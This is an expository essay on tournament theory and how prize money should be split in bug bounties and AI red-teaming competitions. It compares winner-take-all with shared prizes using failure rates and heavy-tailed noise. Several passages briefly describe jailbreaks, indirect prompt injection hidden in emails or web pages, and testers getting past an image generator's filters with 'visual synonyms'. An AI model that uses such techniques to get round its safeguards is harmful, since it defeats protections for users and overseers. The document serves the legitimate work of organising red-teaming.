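# Winner-take-all or shared prizes in red-teaming and bug-bounty competitions

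## How finding flaws is rewarded, and the terms needed to analyse it

Software companies and AI laboratories pay outsiders to find flaws in their products before attackers do. Some pay a set price for each flaw reported, while others run contests with a fixed sum of prize money. The organiser of such a contest has to decide whether to give all the money to the best participant or share it among many. In tournament theory, the branch of economics that studies prizes awarded by rank, the best division depends on the kind of luck that separates winners from losers. Economists developed that answer with salespeople, traders and artists in mind, and it may or may not apply to people hunting for flaws.

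### Bug bounties, red-teaming and jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a programme in which a firm offers outsiders rewards for finding security flaws in its systems. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple all run one. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's programme, which is among the largest, works. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, sorted by the type of flaw and the damage it could do. When a participant sends in a report, Google's engineers check whether it describes a real flaw, compare it with other reports of the same underlying problem, and set the payment. Most reports earn nothing. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

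The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI models, this often means looking for inputs that make the model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that guard models against jailbreaks, red-teamers had to find a technique that drew detailed answers to all eight requests on their list.

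A red-teaming competition opens this work to the public. Participants log on to a website, attack models whose names the organiser hides, and learn at once whether an attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition held on the company Gray Swan's platform and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and several AI laboratories. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent will read while it works for someone else. The 464 participants held 271,588 chats with the models and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded, about one in eight. Such competitions are now routine. Gray Swan ran its prompt-injection contest repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers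 a model from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other laboratories have since co-sponsored a three-week public bounty with large prizes.

Bounties and competitions both produce findings. A finding is a reported flaw, either a hole in software or an input that makes an AI model break its rules.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways its makers never considered. Outsiders are independent and more numerous, and they bring different knowledge and methods. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe examples from testers recruited by OpenAI in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. One group noticed that the speech version of GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice. Another got past the filters of the image generator DALL-E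 with "visual synonyms", which are innocent words for something that looks like the forbidden thing.

Vendors also have a financial reason to offer bounties. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software vendor that faces both malicious and ethical hackers. A bounty makes it more likely that an ethical hacker finds a severe flaw first, and it replaces part of a potentially severe loss with a limited expense that the vendor owes only for results. Because the vendor has no contract for anyone's time and cannot see how hard anyone is working, the payment rule is its main way to get people to search harder.

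### Four payment rules

Suppose an organiser has 10,000 dollars and ten participants. A jury scores each participant's work out of 100. Ada scores 90, Bruno 70 and Chen 65, each with one valid finding. The other seven have no valid finding and each score less than 40 for partial progress.

Under winner-take-all, Ada receives 10,000 dollars and the others receive nothing. In a race, the money goes to whoever submits the first valid finding.

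Under equal prizes by rank, the organiser fixes a number r in advance and pays each of the top r participants 1/r of the budget. With r = 3, Ada, Bruno and Chen receive 3,333 dollars each. With r = 2, Chen receives nothing despite a valid finding. With r = 5, each prize is 2,000 dollars and two of them go to people who found nothing, unless the rules include a standard, meaning a minimum result required for payment.

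Under a split pot, the organiser divides the 10,000 dollars equally among everyone who succeeds. Each person again receives 3,333 dollars, but only because three people succeeded.

Under full payment per finding, the organiser posts a price, say 2,500 dollars, and pays it for every accepted finding. The total has no cap, so three findings cost 7,500 dollars and six cost 15,000.

The rules come apart as the number of successes changes.

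| Rule | One participant succeeds | Three succeed | Six succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10,000 to the finder | 10,000 to the best finder | 10,000 to the best finder |
| Equal prizes by rank (r = 3, no standard) | 3,333 to the finder and to two who found nothing | 3,333 to each finder | 3,333 to each of the three best finders |
| Split pot | 10,000 to the finder | 3,333 to each finder | 1,667 to each finder |
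| Full payment per finding (2,500) | 2,500 in total | 7,500 in total | 15,000 in total |

"Shared prizes" can mean any of the last three rows, which create different incentives. Under equal prizes by rank, a rival's success hurts Bruno only if it pushes him out of the top r. Under a split pot, every additional success by a rival lowers his share, even if the rival did worse than he did. Under full payment per finding, a rival reduces his payment only if both report the same flaw and the organiser refuses to pay for a duplicate. An argument for one kind of sharing is therefore not an argument for the others, and the theorem from tournament theory is about prizes by rank.

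The term "winner-take-all" is also ambiguous. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a crowd looking for a single object, such as a vulnerability, and uses "winner-takes-all" for a rule that gives the whole prize to one person drawn at random from those who find it. For participants who care only about the average payment, this creates the same incentive as splitting the prize equally among the finders, because a one-in-three chance of 10,000 dollars is worth the same to them as a guaranteed payment of about 3,333 dollars.

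### Effort, noise and rank

The usual model of a tournament, which Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, adopt, has two ingredients. Each participant chooses an effort e, which stands for anything costly that goes into the search: hours, skill, computing power. Each also draws a random amount X, the noise, which is the part of measured performance that is luck. Performance is the sum,

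y = e + X,

and the organiser pays by rank, from the highest y to the lowest. Everybody's noise comes from the same distribution, and one person's draw has no bearing on another's. Ada's 90 might be an effort of 50 and luck of 40, and Bruno's 70 an effort of 60 and luck of 10. Bruno worked harder and came second.

Luck of this sort arises, for example, when two equally able people read different parts of the same program and only one part contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues name luck as one reason why pay is only loosely related to effort in bug bounties. The other reasons are differences in skill and background, and uncertainty about whether a bug exists and how long it will take to find.

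### The failure rate

How prizes affect effort depends on the shape of the noise as well as on its size, and the relevant feature of the shape is the failure rate. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x, and f(x) its density, which is roughly the probability of landing in a narrow band around x divided by the width of the band. The failure rate at x is

f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

Among everyone whose luck is at least x, the failure rate at x is the proportion, per unit of luck, whose luck is x or barely more. The name comes from engineering, where x is the age of a machine part and the rate is the risk that a part still working at that age will break down in the next moment. Economists also call it the hazard rate.

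Three distributions cover the possibilities that matter most.

- Uniform noise on [0,1], where all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, has f(x) = 1 and 1 − F(x) = 1 − x. Its failure rate is 1/(1 − x), which is 1 at x = 0, 2 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.9. Luck has a ceiling, and someone close to it has little room left.
- Exponential noise has f(x) = λe^(−λx) and 1 − F(x) = e^(−λx), where λ is a positive constant. The ratio is λ at every x. However lucky someone has been, the chance of a further unit of luck stays the same. No other distribution has a constant failure rate.
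- Pareto noise, in its simplest form, has f(x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1, and 1 − F(x) = 1/x. Its failure rate is 1/x, which is 1 at x = 1 and only 0.1 at x = 10. Half of those who reach 1 also reach 2, but ten in eleven of those who reach 10 also reach 11. The further someone's luck has run, the further it is likely to run.

Noise with an increasing failure rate is called IFR, and noise with a decreasing failure rate is called DFR. The uniform and normal (bell curve) distributions are IFR, the Pareto distribution is DFR, and the exponential distribution is the borderline case.

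### Heavy tails

Pareto noise is also the standard example of a heavy tail. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart explain the term as meaning that extreme values are "more common than expected". More precisely, a tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than it does under any exponential distribution. Pareto noise has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 20, compared with about two in a billion for exponential noise with λ = 1.

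Under the definition just given, heavy tails and falling failure rates are different properties, though they often occur together and some authors define one by the other. Drugov and Ryvkin use the Burr distribution as an example. In one version, its failure rate is 2x/(1 + x²), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then falls. The probability of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x²), so the tail is heavy, but the noise is not DFR because the failure rate rises at first.

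A distribution can also be DFR without having a heavy tail. Suppose half of all draws come from an exponential distribution with rate 1 and half from one with rate 1/3. The failure rate of the mixture starts at 2/3 and falls towards 1/3, because the draws that exceed higher values come increasingly from the distribution with the lower rate. *Asymptotic behavior of a general class of mixture failure rates* describes the same effect in populations of unequal robustness, where the weakest die out first. The mixture's tail still shrinks exponentially, so it is not heavy.

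A few exceptional results on a leaderboard may suggest a heavy tail, but they do not show that the failure rate falls over the whole range of luck.

### What the organiser wants

Drugov and Ryvkin assume an organiser who wants to maximise total effort, the sum of every participant's e. In a sales force, total effort is a reasonable proxy for revenue. In a search for flaws, effort is valuable only for what it uncovers, and an organiser may care more about two other things.

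One possible goal is to maximise the chance of at least one finding. An AI laboratory that will hold back a model if anyone produces a universal jailbreak needs only one success, and a second gives it much less information. Gersbach and colleagues treat this probability as the distinctive goal of a search by a crowd, as opposed to total effort or the best single entry. If k people search and each succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q = 0.1, doubling the number of searchers from ten to twenty raises the chance from 65 to 88 per cent, an increase of about a third.

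The other is coverage, the number or total value of the distinct flaws that all participants find together. It is the natural aim of a vendor who intends to fix everything. If Ada, Bruno and Chen each report a different flaw, coverage is three, but if they all report the same one, it is only one, though they may have worked just as hard. Wang and colleagues measure Google's results this way, counting 957 vulnerabilities, after removing duplicates, from 487 people over two years in the programmes whose rewards Google raised. The organisers of the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025 also seem to have had coverage in view. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), they awarded 171,800 dollars through several leaderboards, for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first, to encourage a variety of strategies.

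A competition can achieve some of these aims without the others. If ten people all spend their nights on the most promising component, they provide a lot of effort and perhaps a good chance of one finding, but little coverage.

### The question

According to the theorem, a single prize draws out the most total effort when noise is IFR, and equal prizes for everyone except the person in last place do so when noise is DFR. This rule may not carry over to finding flaws, because its assumptions fit a sales contest better than a bounty. It assumes that the organiser can rank every participant's performance, but in a bounty most participants may find nothing and tie at zero. It also assumes that one person's luck is independent of another's, but people who search the same code can find the same flaw, or all fail because the code contains none.

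## How the shape of noise decides the number of prizes

The rule that IFR noise calls for one prize and DFR noise for many comes from a paper by Drugov and Ryvkin, published in final form in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2020. The IFR half comes from their earlier paper, *Optimal Tournaments* (2017). Both papers build on the rank-order tournament, which the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen first analysed in 1981 to explain how firms use pay and promotion. The proof is short and shows which features of a contest the answer depends on.

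### The choice of effort

Suppose n participants compete for a budget, and count the whole budget as 1. The organiser gives a share v₁ to first place, v₂ to second place, and so on to vₙ for last place. No share is negative, and a better rank never earns less than a worse one. The participants are equally able and risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payment. Effort e costs a participant c(e), which is convex, so each further hour costs more than the one before. The organiser wants as much total effort as possible.

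A participant who finishes at rank r with probability πᵣ can expect to gain

π₁v₁ + π₂v₂ + … + πₙvₙ − c(e).

A little more effort shifts these probabilities. Let βᵣ stand for the change in πᵣ per unit of extra effort. It pays to keep adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which gives the first-order condition

β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₙvₙ = c′(e),

where c′(e) is the cost of the last unit.

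Drugov and Ryvkin look for an equilibrium in which everybody chooses the same effort. Equal efforts cancel out when the organiser compares results, so luck alone determines the ranking, and each participant has a 1/n chance of finishing at any given rank. Participants still make an effort because working less would lower their expected rank. Since efforts cancel, the β's depend only on the distribution of the noise and on n.

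The β's add up to zero, because other ranks must lose whatever probability one rank gains. More effort always makes first place more likely and last place less likely, so β₁ is positive and βₙ is negative. Money for last place therefore reduces effort, so vₙ should be zero. If the organiser pays everybody the same amount, the left-hand side of the condition is zero and nobody works.

Akerlof and Holden (2010), in *The nature of tournaments*, calculate the β's for several distributions. For uniform noise on an interval of length 1, β₁ is 1, βₙ is −1 and the others are zero. An extra 0.01 of effort raises the chance of coming first by one percentage point and lowers the chance of coming last by the same amount. The chance of coming fourth doesn't change, because the participant is as likely to climb out of fourth place as into it. For normal noise, the β's are also large in magnitude at the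 two ends and small in between. An employer who can demote or dismiss people can use the fear of coming last to motivate them, and Akerlof and Holden find that the best tournament for risk-averse workers often punishes the worst performers more than it rewards the best. The organiser in Drugov and Ryvkin's model can't punish anyone and can only award prizes.

The cost of effort appears only on the right-hand side of the condition. Because costs are convex, c′(e) rises with e, so a larger left-hand side always means more effort. The steepness of the cost curve therefore affects how much effort a schedule produces, but not which schedule is best. With the quadratic cost c(e) = ke²/2, for instance, effort equals the left-hand side divided by k, so doubling the left-hand side doubles effort.

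Cost curves matter more in some other models. In 2001, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied contests without luck, in which participants differ in ability and each knows only their own. A single prize is best in these contests if effort costs are linear or concave, whatever the distribution of ability, but several prizes can be better if costs are convex.

### Prizes as gaps

Describing the prizes by the gaps between neighbouring ranks makes the organiser's problem easier. If a budget of 10,000 dollars is divided into prizes of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000, the gap is 2,000 dollars between first and second place, 1,000 between second and third, and 2,000 between third and fourth, which receives nothing.

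A gap of the same size costs more lower in the ranking. To open a gap of 1,000 dollars between second and third place, the organiser has to add 1,000 dollars to both the first and second prizes, or else second place would earn more than first, so the gap costs 2,000 dollars. In general, a gap of size dᵣ between rank r and rank r + 1 costs r × dᵣ. In the example, the three gaps cost 2,000, 2,000 and 6,000 dollars, which adds up to the budget.

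A participant collects the gap at r by finishing in the top r. Let Bᵣ be the increase in the chance of doing so per unit of extra effort, which is β₁ + β₂ + … + βᵣ. The organiser then has to choose the gaps that maximise

B₁d₁ + B₂d₂ + … + Bₙ₋₁dₙ₋₁

subject to

d₁ + 2d₂ + … + (n − 1)dₙ₋₁ = 1,

with no gap below zero. This is a linear programme, a problem in which both the goal and the budget are simple weighted sums. It resembles shopping for a single nutrient when each food has a fixed price and a fixed content: the shopper should spend everything on the food with the most nutrient per dollar. Here the "food" is a gap at rank r, its price is r, and its content is Bᵣ. The organiser should find the r with the highest Bᵣ/r, which Drugov and Ryvkin call r*, and spend the whole budget there.

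If a prize schedule has only one gap, the top r* contestants receive equal prizes and everyone else receives nothing. Winner-take-all is the case r* = 1.

The same reasoning explains why graded prizes cannot do better. The schedule of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 dollars amounts to three contests run at once: 2,000 dollars for the winner alone, 2,000 split equally between the top two, and 6,000 split equally among the top three. Its incentive is a weighted average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the largest of the three. If two values of r tie for the highest Bᵣ/r, a mixture of them does as well as either alone.

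This step depends on participants being risk-neutral. If they dislike risk, they value the first thousand dollars more than the fifth, and several levels of prizes may be best.

### Near ties and the failure rate

The simplest way to find how Bᵣ/r depends on luck is to analyze near ties, as *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) does.

Suppose there is a gap between rank r and rank r + 1. A tiny amount of extra effort helps Bruno across it only if he was going to finish at rank r + 1 with the person at rank r barely ahead of him. His chance of finishing at rank r + 1 is 1/n. If that happens with luck x, exactly r rivals have had more luck than he has. Each of them has a luck within a small distance δ above x with probability h(x) × δ, where h is the failure rate. This is just what the failure rate measures: among those above x, the proportion who are barely above it. With r such rivals,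 the chance that one of them is within reach is r × h(x) × δ. Averaging over Bruno's possible luck gives

Bᵣ = (r/n) × E[h(X₍ₙ₋ᵣ:ₙ₎)].

The symbol E stands for an average, and X₍ₙ₋ᵣ:ₙ₎ for the (n − r)th lowest of n draws of luck, known as an order statistic. Counted from the top, it is the draw at rank r + 1, which is Bruno's. Dividing by the cost of the gap, r, gives the incentive per unit of budget:

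Bᵣ/r = (1/n) × E[h(X₍ₙ₋ᵣ:ₙ₎)].

The r drops out, leaving only the failure rate at the cut-off. Two effects cancel exactly when a prize extends further down the ranking: it costs more because more people collect it, but someone just outside the prizes also has more rivals above them to overtake.

The theorem follows because adding prizes moves the cut-off down the ranking, to people with less luck. If the failure rate increases with luck, it is highest at the top, and the best choice is r = 1. If the failure rate decreases with luck, it is highest at the bottom, and the best choice is r = n − 1, which means equal prizes for all but the person in last place. If the failure rate is constant, every prize schedule that gives nothing to last place produces the same effort.

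Like uniform and normal noise, logistic noise is IFR, as *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) notes. Gumbel noise is also IFR, and it produces the same equilibrium as a contest in which effort earns chances of winning, as buying tickets does in a lottery. Economists had shown in 2012 that such a contest should have one prize, and the theorem explains why.

### Ten participants

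With n = 10, the formula gives simple results for the three distributions introduced earlier.

For uniform noise on [0,1], the failure rate at the cut-off averages 10/r, and dividing by n = 10 gives an incentive of 1/r. For exponential noise, the average is λ at every cut-off, so the incentive is λ/10. For Pareto noise, the average is (r + 1)/11, so the incentive is (r + 1)/110.

| Equal prizes for the top r | Uniform | Exponential (λ = 1) | Pareto |
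|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the table are best compared within a column, because the three kinds of noise also differ in how widely they are spread. With quadratic costs, effort is proportional to these numbers. Under uniform noise, one prize of $10,000 produces nine times as much effort as nine prizes of $1,111. Under Pareto noise, the nine prizes produce five times as much effort as the single prize.

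The distances between neighbours in the ranking explain the difference. Ten draws of uniform noise are, on average, 1/11 apart at every rank. Near ties are therefore equally likely throughout the ranking, so the organiser should put the prize gap at the top, where it is cheapest. With exponential noise, the average distance is 1 between first and second, 1/2 between second and third, and 1/9 between ninth and tenth. A near tie is nine times as likely at the bottom as at the top, but a prize gap there also costs nine times as much.

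Pareto noise spreads the leaders much further apart. With ten participants, the average distance between second and third is 5, compared with 0.14 between ninth and tenth, and the leader's average margin over second is infinite. Whoever is second usually can't catch up by working a little harder. A near tie is 45 times as likely between ninth and tenth as between first and second, which more than makes up for having to pay nine equal prizes instead of one to create a prize gap there.

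Under Pareto noise, the incentive rises with each added prize up to the ninth, then falls to zero with the tenth, as the last row of the table shows. The DFR optimum motivates contestants only through their wish to avoid last place, so an organiser who took the theorem as a recommendation to pay everybody equally would replace the best schedule with the worst. The exception is a contest with a minimum standard, where Drugov and colleagues show that everyone who meets the standard can share the money.

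Graded prizes fall between a single prize and three equal ones. Splitting the budget 50%, 30% and 20% among the top three gives 0.5 under uniform noise, which is better than three equal prizes and worse than one. It gives 0.031 under Pareto noise, where the order is reversed. Drugov and Ryvkin prove more generally that if the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal and uniform noise, moving money from a lower rank to a higher one never reduces effort. This log-concavity condition is stronger than IFR, which is enough to identify the best schedule but not to rank all the others.

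A similar result holds for recognition. Suppose a leaderboard sorts participants into tiers, and the value of a tier is the number of people below it minus the number above. Drugov and Ryvkin find that the top tier should hold one person under IFR noise and everyone except the last-place participant under DFR noise.

Real contests offer only indirect support. Drugov and Ryvkin cite field experiments that Noah Lim, Michael Ahearne and Sung Ham published in 2009, with groups of 15 professional salespeople. In one of them, five prizes of 60 dollars produced over 50 per cent more sales than a single prize of 300 dollars. Drugov and Ryvkin infer from these sales that the noise in the salespeople's results had a heavy tail, but nobody measured the noise separately, and salespeople who disliked risk might have responded the same way. In a second experiment, five equal prizes of 40 dollars did about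 as well as six graded prizes with the same total, but the theory makes no general prediction about that comparison.

### Failure rates that rise and then fall

The formula still applies when the failure rate rises and then falls, as it does for the Burr distribution described earlier. In that case, the best number of prizes can lie between the extremes.

With ten participants, the best number of prizes is three if the noise follows a Burr distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x³). The failure rate of this distribution is 3x²/(1 + x³), which peaks at about x = 1.26, and a third of all draws exceed that value. If the probability of exceeding x is instead 1/(1 + x²), half of all draws lie above the peak, and four and five prizes tie for best. In both cases, the best cut-off lies where the failure rate is close to its highest.

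Choosing a single prize by mistake loses less incentive here than it does under Pareto noise. In the version with x³, one prize gives an incentive of 0.139 and three give 0.152, which is 9 per cent more. With x², one prize gives 0.072 and four give 0.095, which is about a third more. Offering too many prizes is worse, since nine prizes in the x³ version give only 0.052.

The difference between the two versions reflects a general pattern. Drugov and Ryvkin rank noise distributions by how prone they are to rare, very large values, and show that the best number of prizes never falls as this tendency increases.

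When the failure rate has a single interior peak, r* never falls as the number of participants, n, grows, and one prize is no longer best once n is large enough. In a small group, the second-highest draw of luck probably lies below the peak, where the failure rate is still rising, so the organiser does better to put the gap at the top. In a large group, the best few draws lie far out in the tail, where the failure rate has already fallen and the leaders are a long way apart, so the organiser does better to put the gap further down, where participants are closer together.

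For the x³ version, the best number of prizes is a third of the number of participants, rounded down, which gives one prize for five participants, three for ten and 33 for a hundred. If the luck of the 464 participants in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition had followed this distribution, and the other assumptions had held, the best schedule would have had 154 equal prizes. A single prize is therefore harder to justify in a contest that anyone can enter online than in one among five invited teams, because the failure rate has to keep rising far into the tail.

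If the organiser offers only one prize and luck is heavy-tailed, adding participants can reduce total effort, as Ryvkin and Drugov show in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*. For example, with Pareto noise and quadratic effort costs, and as long as an equilibrium exists, total effort under winner-take-all is proportional to 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of participants. Going from ten participants to a hundred therefore cuts total effort by about nine tenths. With equal prizes for all but the last, total effort is proportional to n/(n + 1), so the same increase in participants raises it slightly.

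### Small contests

Twenty years before the general theorem, Krishna and Morgan (1998) showed in *The winner-take-all principle in small tournaments* that a single prize is best for up to four risk-neutral participants or up to three risk-averse ones. They assumed a fixed budget and noise whose density is symmetric with a single peak. Akerlof and Holden call these assumptions "somewhat restrictive".

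Drugov and Ryvkin found that for risk-neutral participants, only the symmetry of the noise matters. If good and bad luck are mirror images, a near tie between the top two is as likely as one between the bottom two, and a near tie r places from the top is as likely as one r places from the bottom. Rewarding the gap nearer the top costs less prize money, so it is always the better choice. With three or more participants, fewer than half should therefore receive a prize, which means a single prize when there are four.

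The result holds only for up to four participants. With five, Drugov and Ryvkin give an example of symmetric, single-peaked noise with extremely heavy tails (a t-distribution with half a degree of freedom) for which two prizes are best. Without symmetry, the result can fail with just three participants. Under Pareto noise, one prize then gives an incentive of 0.167 and two prizes give 0.25. A small field therefore justifies winner-take-all only if the organiser also has reason to think that very good luck is no more common than equally bad luck.

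### When an equilibrium exists

The derivation so far assumes a common level of effort from which nobody wants to depart. Such a level may not exist if luck affects performance too little. Suppose luck can move a score by no more than a point. Anyone who works slightly harder than the rest is then almost certain to win, so the others respond by working harder still. Eventually the work is no longer worth the prize money an average participant can expect, and somebody does better by giving up. Once that person drops out, the others can work a little less, and effort never settles at a common level.

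Drugov and Ryvkin give conditions that rule this out. The cost of effort must curve upwards steeply enough, relative to the height and slope of the noise density, that no participant gains by departing from the effort level the others choose. That effort must also cost each of the n participants no more than the average payment, 1/n of the budget. If ten participants compete for 10,000 dollars, none will put in effort that costs them more than 1,000 dollars. Both conditions are harder to meet when luck varies less or there are more participants.

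The conditions limit the spread of the noise much more than its shape. Normal, exponential and Pareto noise can all satisfy them, so the theorem can compare light tails with heavy ones.

For uniform noise on [0,1], ten participants and an effort cost of ke²/2, the original conditions require k to be greater than 126. *Robust Tournaments* lowers this threshold to 18. Both conditions guarantee an equilibrium for every possible prize schedule, so they are stricter than any one schedule requires. For a single prize, the exact threshold is 9. Effort under a single prize is 1/k, so it can be at most a ninth of the distance between the worst luck and the best. In this example, the theorem therefore covers only contests in which luck can change results by much more than the effort the prize induces. The equilibrium the rule relies on does not exist if skilled work decides the outcome almost completely.

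### Assumptions that flaw-finding may violate

The derivation relies on the following assumptions, any of which may fail in a bug bounty or a red-teaming competition.

- Performance is effort plus luck, and more effort raises the result without changing the distribution of the luck.
- Participants take the distribution of their luck as given. If they can choose it along with their effort, winner-take-all is best for a wide variety of cost functions, as Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, show.
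- The organiser knows the shape of the noise.
- One participant's luck is independent of another's.
- Results vary continuously, so exact ties never happen and the organiser can rank everyone from first to last.
- Prizes depend on rank alone, and a participant can win one without a valid finding.
- There is something to find, and everybody knows it.
- All participants choose their effort at the same time, without seeing how the others are getting on and without sharing tools or methods.
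- The participants are equally able, and their number is fixed.
- They are neutral towards risk and feel losses no more keenly than gains. Ryvkin and Wu (2024), in *The psychology of prizes*, find that aversion to losses favours more equal prizes.
- The budget is fixed, and handling results costs the organiser nothing.
- The organiser wants total effort, and does not mind whether ten people find ten flaws or the same one.

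## How effort enters the result: scores, races and stopping times

The failure rate in the theorem is that of the luck X in y = e + X. An organiser is more likely to have data on something else, such as how many days participants took to find their first flaw. Discovery times also have a failure rate, which is the chance per day that someone who has found nothing so far will find something. If that chance falls as the search goes on, it does not follow that the noise is DFR or that many participants should share the money.

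The best prizes also depend on how effort affects the result, so that conclusion does not follow. Effort can add to a score, multiply luck, speed up a search or prolong it. The examples below apply Drugov and Ryvkin's model to the first three cases and a simple stopping rule to the fourth. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from studies of real bounties.

### Luck that adds to effort

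Suppose a jury gives points for a set of attacks. An extra hour of work earns everybody about the same number of points, and some participants also get a bonus by chance. The model y = e + X and the theorem then apply directly. If the bonus follows a Pareto distribution, everyone except the last-placed participant should receive an equal prize.

### Luck that multiplies effort

In many searches, an hour is worth more to a lucky participant. If Ada happens to start on a component with ten times as many mistakes as Bruno's, each hour may bring her ten times as many findings. The result is then

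y = e × X.

Taking logarithms never changes the order of positive numbers, so ranking people by y is the same as ranking them by

log y = log e + log X.

As Ryvkin and Drugov point out, this is again an additive contest, with log e in place of effort and log X in place of luck. Raising log e by 0.01 means working about 1 per cent more, which costs 0.01 × e × c′(e), so participants add effort until e × c′(e), rather than c′(e), equals the incentive from the prizes.

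Now let X be Pareto, with probability 1/x of exceeding x. The probability that log X exceeds z is the probability that X exceeds exp(z), which is exp(−z). So log X is exponential, its failure rate is constant, and every schedule that pays nothing to last place produces the same effort. Ada's lead may still be enormous, but the value of an extra hour grows in proportion to the gaps between neighbours towards the top of the ranking, so the two effects cancel.

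Giebe and Gürtler (2026), in *When is a contest “additive”?*, give a general rule. They allow the result to be any smooth function that increases with both effort and luck, and calculate how much luck one more unit of effort can replace. In the additive contest the answer is always one unit. In the multiplicative contest it is X/e, so effort replaces more luck for people who have a lot of it. Whenever this exchange rate is a product of one factor that depends only on effort and another, q(x), that depends only on luck, a change of scale makes the contest additive. The best prizes then depend on

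q(x) × h(x),

where h is the failure rate of X. If the product rises with x, one prize is best. If it falls, everyone but the last should share the money, and if it is constant, only the zero for last place matters. For Pareto luck that multiplies effort, the product is x × 1/x = 1. For exponential luck that multiplies effort, it is λx, which rises, so a single prize is best even though the same luck added to effort would make all these schedules equal.

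Luck can also both add to effort and multiply it, as in y = e + X + eX. Then q(x) = 1 + x, and for Pareto luck the product is 1 + 1/x, which falls from 2 towards 1 as x grows. Equal prizes for all but the last are again best, but by a smaller margin. With ten participants, they give about 60 per cent more incentive than a single prize, compared with five times as much when luck only adds.

Some functions do not split in this way. With y = e + X + eX², for example, the exchange rate depends on both effort and luck, so the best schedule could in principle change as people work harder. Giebe and Gürtler show that the same rule still works if the exchange rate times the failure rate moves in the same direction at every level of effort. Their result also requires that an equilibrium exists and that extra effort yields diminishing returns relative to its cost.

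### Races and lotteries

Many bounties pay whoever reports a flaw first. Suppose effort is the number of tests a participant runs per day, and each test has the same small chance of exposing a flaw. Doubling the effort then halves the expected time to discovery. The discovery time is

T = E/e,

where E is exponential luck with an average of 1. Because a shorter time is better, the organiser in effect ranks people by −log T, which is

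−log T = log e − log E.

The luck here is −log E. It is at most z when E is at least exp(−z), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−z)). That is the Gumbel distribution, which has an increasing failure rate (IFR), so a winner-take-all prize draws out the most effort.

The calculation assumes that participants choose their effort once, at the start, and that its cost doesn't depend on how long the race lasts, as when someone buys servers. It also assumes that the organiser can rank the later finishers, because otherwise the organiser couldn't award a second prize to compare with the first.

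In this race, a participant's chance of finishing first is their effort divided by everyone's effort. If Ada runs 300 tests a day, Bruno 200 and Chen 100, their chances are 50, 33 and 17 per cent. This is the lottery-like contest mentioned earlier, called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980. In the general version, participant i wins with probability

eᵢˢ / (e₁ˢ + e₂ˢ + … + eₙˢ),

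where the exponent s measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. If effort costs the same per unit throughout, each of n participants spends a share s(n − 1)/n² of a single prize. For s = 1, ten participants and 10,000 dollars, that is 900 dollars each and 9,000 dollars in total.

In a race with exponent s, a competitor who exerts effort e has a discovery time that exceeds t with probability exp(−(et)ˢ). The failure rate rises over time for s = 2, is constant for s = 1, and falls for s = 1/2. On the log scale, luck follows a Gumbel distribution in every case, and s changes only its spread. Lowering s from 1 to 1/2 reduces each person's effort from 900 dollars to 450 dollars, but a single prize remains best. Whether the failure rate rises or falls therefore doesn't affect the best number of prizes in these races.

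In *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, Schweinzer and Segev gave the 2012 proof, mentioned earlier, that such a contest should have one prize. The proof requires an equilibrium in which all participants choose the same effort, which may not exist for larger exponents. With ten participants, constant unit costs and an exponent above 10/9, that equilibrium would require each participant to spend more than the 1,000 dollars they can expect to win. Schweinzer and Segev show that sharing the prize can then reduce effort enough to make an equilibrium possible.

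The lottery also describes contests that aren't decided by speed. Suppose participants write many attacks and the organiser counts only each person's best one. If all attempts are independent and equally promising, each is equally likely to be the best overall, like a ticket in a lottery. Giebe and Gürtler show that, after a change of scale, a participant's score in this contest is the logarithm of effort plus a luck term with a Gumbel distribution. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality among single attempts. Even if quality is Pareto, so that a few scores are far higher than the rest, a single prize produces the most effort. Heavy-tailed scores are therefore poor evidence for sharing prizes in a contest where people make repeated attempts and submit their best.

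### Luck in the speed of the search

Participants in a real race do not all search at the same speed for the same effort, because some happen to start in a more promising place. To include this, multiply the discovery rate by a second piece of luck, L, which is also exponential with an average of 1:

T = E/(eL).

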